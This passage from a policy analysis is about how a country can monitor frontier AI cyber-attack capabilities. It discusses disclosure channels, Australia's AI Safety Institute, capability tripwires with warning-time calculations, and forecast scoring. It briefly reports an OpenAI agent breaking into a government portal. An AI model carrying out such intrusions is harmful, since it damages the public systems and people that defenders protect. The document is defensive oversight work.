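Checks that take little time or money can be frequent, even for pathways that rank low. Reading the security news for signs of a theft takes an hour a week, while paying a private firm to test a model might use up a month's budget, so the ranking should be used mainly to decide where the expensive checks go.

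### What the channels miss

The best evidence about a capability comes from tests by an independent institute. Few countries can run such tests on unreleased models, so most depend on the results other institutes share. An institute can share results only for models it has tested, and its agreement with the developer may limit what it can share.

Developers' own reports come earlier. Some are voluntary, while others are required by law and go into registers, such as the notices that developers of models with systemic risk must send to the European Commission. A register can include a model before the public hears of it, but only if the developer reports it. The invented country also has no right to read the Commission's files.

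Anyone can view hub pages, which show a release within minutes. They don't show private copies, and their download counts don't show how many people use a model or where they live.

Threat intelligence is what security agencies and companies learn about attackers and their methods. It can show that a pathway is in use, but the published totals are hard to interpret. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Says AI Could Shorten the Time Needed to Exploit Cyber Flaws* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate responded to 1,524 incidents in the year to June 2026, 20% more than the year before, while its warnings of potentially malicious activity rose by 80%. An analyst who measured the AI threat by warnings would therefore estimate four times as much growth as one who measured it by incidents. An agency that gets better at spotting suspicious activity will also send more warnings, even if attackers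 do nothing new.

Incident notices give the most detail about a particular system, but they depend on the developer detecting an incident and choosing to report it. A company may stay quiet because it expects the government to use its report against it. Australia's "limited use" protections already restrict how the government can use certain information that companies volunteer. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Piper Alderman, reports that a parliamentary committee wants to expand these protections for frontier AI companies. Such protection should bring in more reports, but if it covered too much, companies would have less reason to prevent incidents.

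### Passing early findings to defenders

Researchers who find a flaw in software often tell its maker privately and wait for a fix before publishing. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for dual-use AI capabilities, which it defines as those that pose a serious risk to public safety or security but may also help defenders.

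The proposal has three roles. A finder, such as a developer or an independent researcher, discovers that a model has a dangerous ability and reports it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator decides which reports matter and sends those to defenders, the agencies and companies that can act on the risk. The defenders then get as much time as possible before the public finds out.

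Suppose a developer finds during testing that its new model passes the hospital test. Without such an arrangement, hospitals might first read about this in the system card on release day. The coordinator could instead tell the agency responsible for hospitals weeks earlier, and the agency could use the model to look for flaws in hospital networks. O'Brien and colleagues work through a similar case, in which the government and developers use a model's attacking skill to protect critical infrastructure.

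Defenders need more time to deal with a hazardous AI capability than the usual practice for software flaws allows. The maker of a program can fix a flaw once and send everyone the update, but no single update protects every hospital from a model that is good at breaking into networks.

Finders also need to know what to report. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A company worried about liability might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while one worried that the law won't protect it might report too little. The paper recommends describing these capabilities in a common vocabulary and sorting reports by urgency.

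Governments have adopted parts of this since 2024, but nobody appears to have built the whole chain. In the United States, the proposal would have strengthened a reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order asking US companies to share their most powerful models for government cybersecurity tests before release. According to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*, the tests can begin up to 30 days before a wider release, while an earlier draft, which Trump shelved in May, reportedly allowed 90. The voluntary scheme gives the US government early findings, but these may not reach organisations such as hospitals.

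Project Glasswing came closer to the last step, because its partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws before the public had a comparable model. But Anthropic chose the partners, and a government coordinator might have chosen others.

Even the full proposal would not cover the invented country. The proposal's coordinator and lead agencies are all in the US government, so a hospital abroad would benefit only if one of them passed the warning on. The country would have to arrange for such warnings separately, preferably with a named contact and an agreed list of capabilities that justify one.

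### How Australia keeps watch

Australia has no frontier developer, but two of its government bodies do much of this work. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, monitors the emerging capabilities of advanced models, including agents, and how AI affects families, businesses and society, according to its *About us* page. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), one of the institute's technical partners, watches for attacks on networks. The Straits Times reports that the ASD has found hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea targeting Australia and its allies.

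The institute describes its work as covering what models can do and what harm they cause, the two ends of a pathway, but doesn't mention the hubs, inference providers and resellers in between. Someone in the Australian government may track these without disclosing it, but there is no public sign that anyone is responsible for this.

In *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech, assistant minister for technology Charlton said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. He didn't name the models or say whether the institute got them before release. The institute works with regulators but isn't one, so any access it has to models depends on agreements with the developers.

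Australia's AI Safety Institute also has little money. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, gives its budget as A$29.4 million over four years, or about A$7.4 million a year. Singapore, with less than a quarter of Australia's population, spends around A$11 million a year on its institute, and Canada spends about A$10 million. The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, well over ten times Australia's budget, and more than 100 technical staff. The UK figures come from *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (EIN Presswire, 2025), a release from campaigners who wanted Australia to follow the UK's example.

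Australia makes up for some of this by working with other countries. In May 2026 it signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods, expertise and intelligence on risks. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* adds that the British and Australian institutes will track how frontier systems could be used in cyberattacks, and may exchange staff. Australia also takes part in an international network's test exercises, some of which have covered data leaks, fraud and cyber threats from AI agents. These exercises aim to improve the tests, which is useful but doesn't amount to early warning about a particular model.

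Access to unreleased models has been much less dependable. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it reportedly briefed Australian agencies without letting them use it. In early June the company extended access to the Australian government and some private companies. About two weeks later the US directive on foreign users cut Australia off, according to Information Age's *Australia loses access to Anthropic’s most advanced AI*. (The directive named Mythos 5, while Australia had been promised Mythos Preview, so it isn't clear exactly what the agencies lost.)

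A bigger budget wouldn't necessarily have given Australia access to new models. Singapore outspends Australia and had no direct access to Mythos in May. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites Politico's sources as saying that in September the White House asked both companies not to share their newest models with the UK's institute until US authorities had tested them. The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5 and new GPT-6 models. Earlier that month, Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, although the UK's institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its release. If the UK's institute can't test a model, it has no results to share with Australia under their agreement, so one US government decision can leave both countries without test results.

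How much this matters depends on what the access is for. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports official guidance that Australian agencies don't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix basic security first. That seems right for an agency with unpatched servers, but an analyst trying to predict what attackers will have in six months still needs to know what the new model can do.

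Australia is now trying to make voluntary cooperation by AI companies compulsory. Under plans announced on 10 November 2026, frontier AI companies that operate there would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. The parliamentary committee also wants the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) to get early access to new models from companies that train frontier models in Australia (UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*). This approach could work only on companies that want to build data centres there.

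None of this is law yet, and Piper Alderman lists what is still undecided, including which companies would be covered, what counts as an incident and what "rapidly" means.

### Setting a tripwire early enough

A tripwire is a measured AI capability that triggers an action agreed in advance, so that work such as a security review can start before damage is done. In late September 2026, Australia ordered its departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). An OpenAI agent had already broken into the Medicare statistics portal.

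*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) develops the idea of tripwires mainly for AI companies. A company promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if necessary. Two of the paper's six candidate tripwires concern cyberattacks. One is the ability to greatly strengthen the cyber operations of a state programme with moderate resources, and the other is the ability to greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new security flaws.

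He looks for threats with a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion. An attack on one hospital would fall far short of either amount. The invented country can set its tripwires lower because they trigger less demanding actions. It can start work on its own networks, although it can't delay a foreign model.

Karnofsky also suggests pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. A model that passes might still fail in the real world, but since no harder practical test remains, people should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability. The hospital test could serve as a limit eval. Analysts can then design cheaper tests of the skills a model would need to pass it. A model that fails those tests probably lacks the full capability.

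A tripwire is useful only if the warning it gives is longer than the time defenders need. For open weights, the warning time is

*W* = *L* − *d*,

where *L* is the lag between the first closed model to pass the test and the first open-weight one, and *d* is the time it takes the country to learn about the closed model. Recent cyber lags have run from about four to seven months. Suppose the news takes a month to arrive and the hospital needs six months to replace its booking server and separate its networks. The warning is then three to six months. At best the hospital finishes on the day the weights come out, and at worst it is three months late.

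The country can gain time by hearing sooner or by reacting to a weaker capability. If a developer warns the country a month before release, *d* equals −1. The country could also start the work when a closed model first gets halfway through the test, which is assumed here to happen two to six months before one passes.

| What starts the work | Shortest warning | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model passes, and the news takes a month | 3 months | 6 months |
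| A closed model passes, and the developer warns a month before release | 5 months | 8 months |
| A closed model gets halfway, and the news takes a month | 5 months | 12 months |
| A closed model gets halfway, and the developer warns a month before release | 7 months | 14 months |

Only the last tripwire gives the hospital the six months it needs across the whole range. If the developer won't promise a warning, the analysts could choose an even earlier sign, such as a model that gets a quarter of the way, or the hospital could find a way to finish its work in five months.

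These numbers apply only to open weights, and a future lag could be shorter than any so far. A closed model can be available to the public through a hosted service on the day it passes. The halfway tripwire would then give one to five months of warning, and the hospital would have to rely on the service's safeguards for the rest of the time. If a model were stolen before release, there could be no warning.

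Tripwires suit slow jobs, such as replacing a server, but the hospital has to install security updates quickly whether or not a model has set one off.

### False alarms and missed releases

An early tripwire will produce more false alarms. Suppose 20 new models a year are capable enough to warrant a quick test, and one of them would pass the full hospital test. The quick test flags 90% of the models that would pass the full test and wrongly flags 10% of those that wouldn't. In an average year it would produce 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about a third of its alarms would be correct.

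Responding to an alarm that may be false can still be worthwhile. If the response costs $200,000 and would prevent $2 million of expected damage when the alarm is correct, it pays for itself if the alarm has more than a 10% chance of being correct. But hospital managers who have already spent money on two false alarms may ignore a third alarm. The government can avoid some of this by responding in stages. If the model passes a quick test, the hospital checks its backups and lists its internet-facing systems, which it should do anyway. It pays for the new server only if the model also passes the full test. If the full test takes two weeks, the hospital has two weeks less to install the server.

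Missed releases are harder to count, but two teams can estimate how many there are by searching separately, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 18 relevant models in a quarter and the other finds 15, with 12 on both lists, for a total of 21 different models. If the searches were independent, the estimated total is 18 × 15 ÷ 12, or 22.5, so the teams have probably missed one or two. The true total may be higher, because both teams will look first at Hugging Face and overlook the same models elsewhere.

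The analysts should also record every forecast with its date and probability, and later compare it with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Monthly forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.083 |
| Always 10% | 0.077 |
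| 60% in the month of the release, because the developer had announced a date, and 5% in every other month | 0.016 |

An analyst who never expected a release scores almost as well as one who always gave a 10% chance of one, so the review should look at the months with releases separately. With one or two such months a year, it will take a long time to tell skill from luck.

Each surprise should lead to a specific correction. If the model came from a company that wasn't on the list, the analysts add it and ask why they missed it. If an expected company published sooner than they thought, they shorten its lag and recalculate the warning time. If the model was too large for the domestic GPU cloud, they correct the hardware entry.

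The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk can now go out of date in months instead of years. Reviewing pathways every three months, and again after any surprise, would fit that pace better than reviewing them annually.
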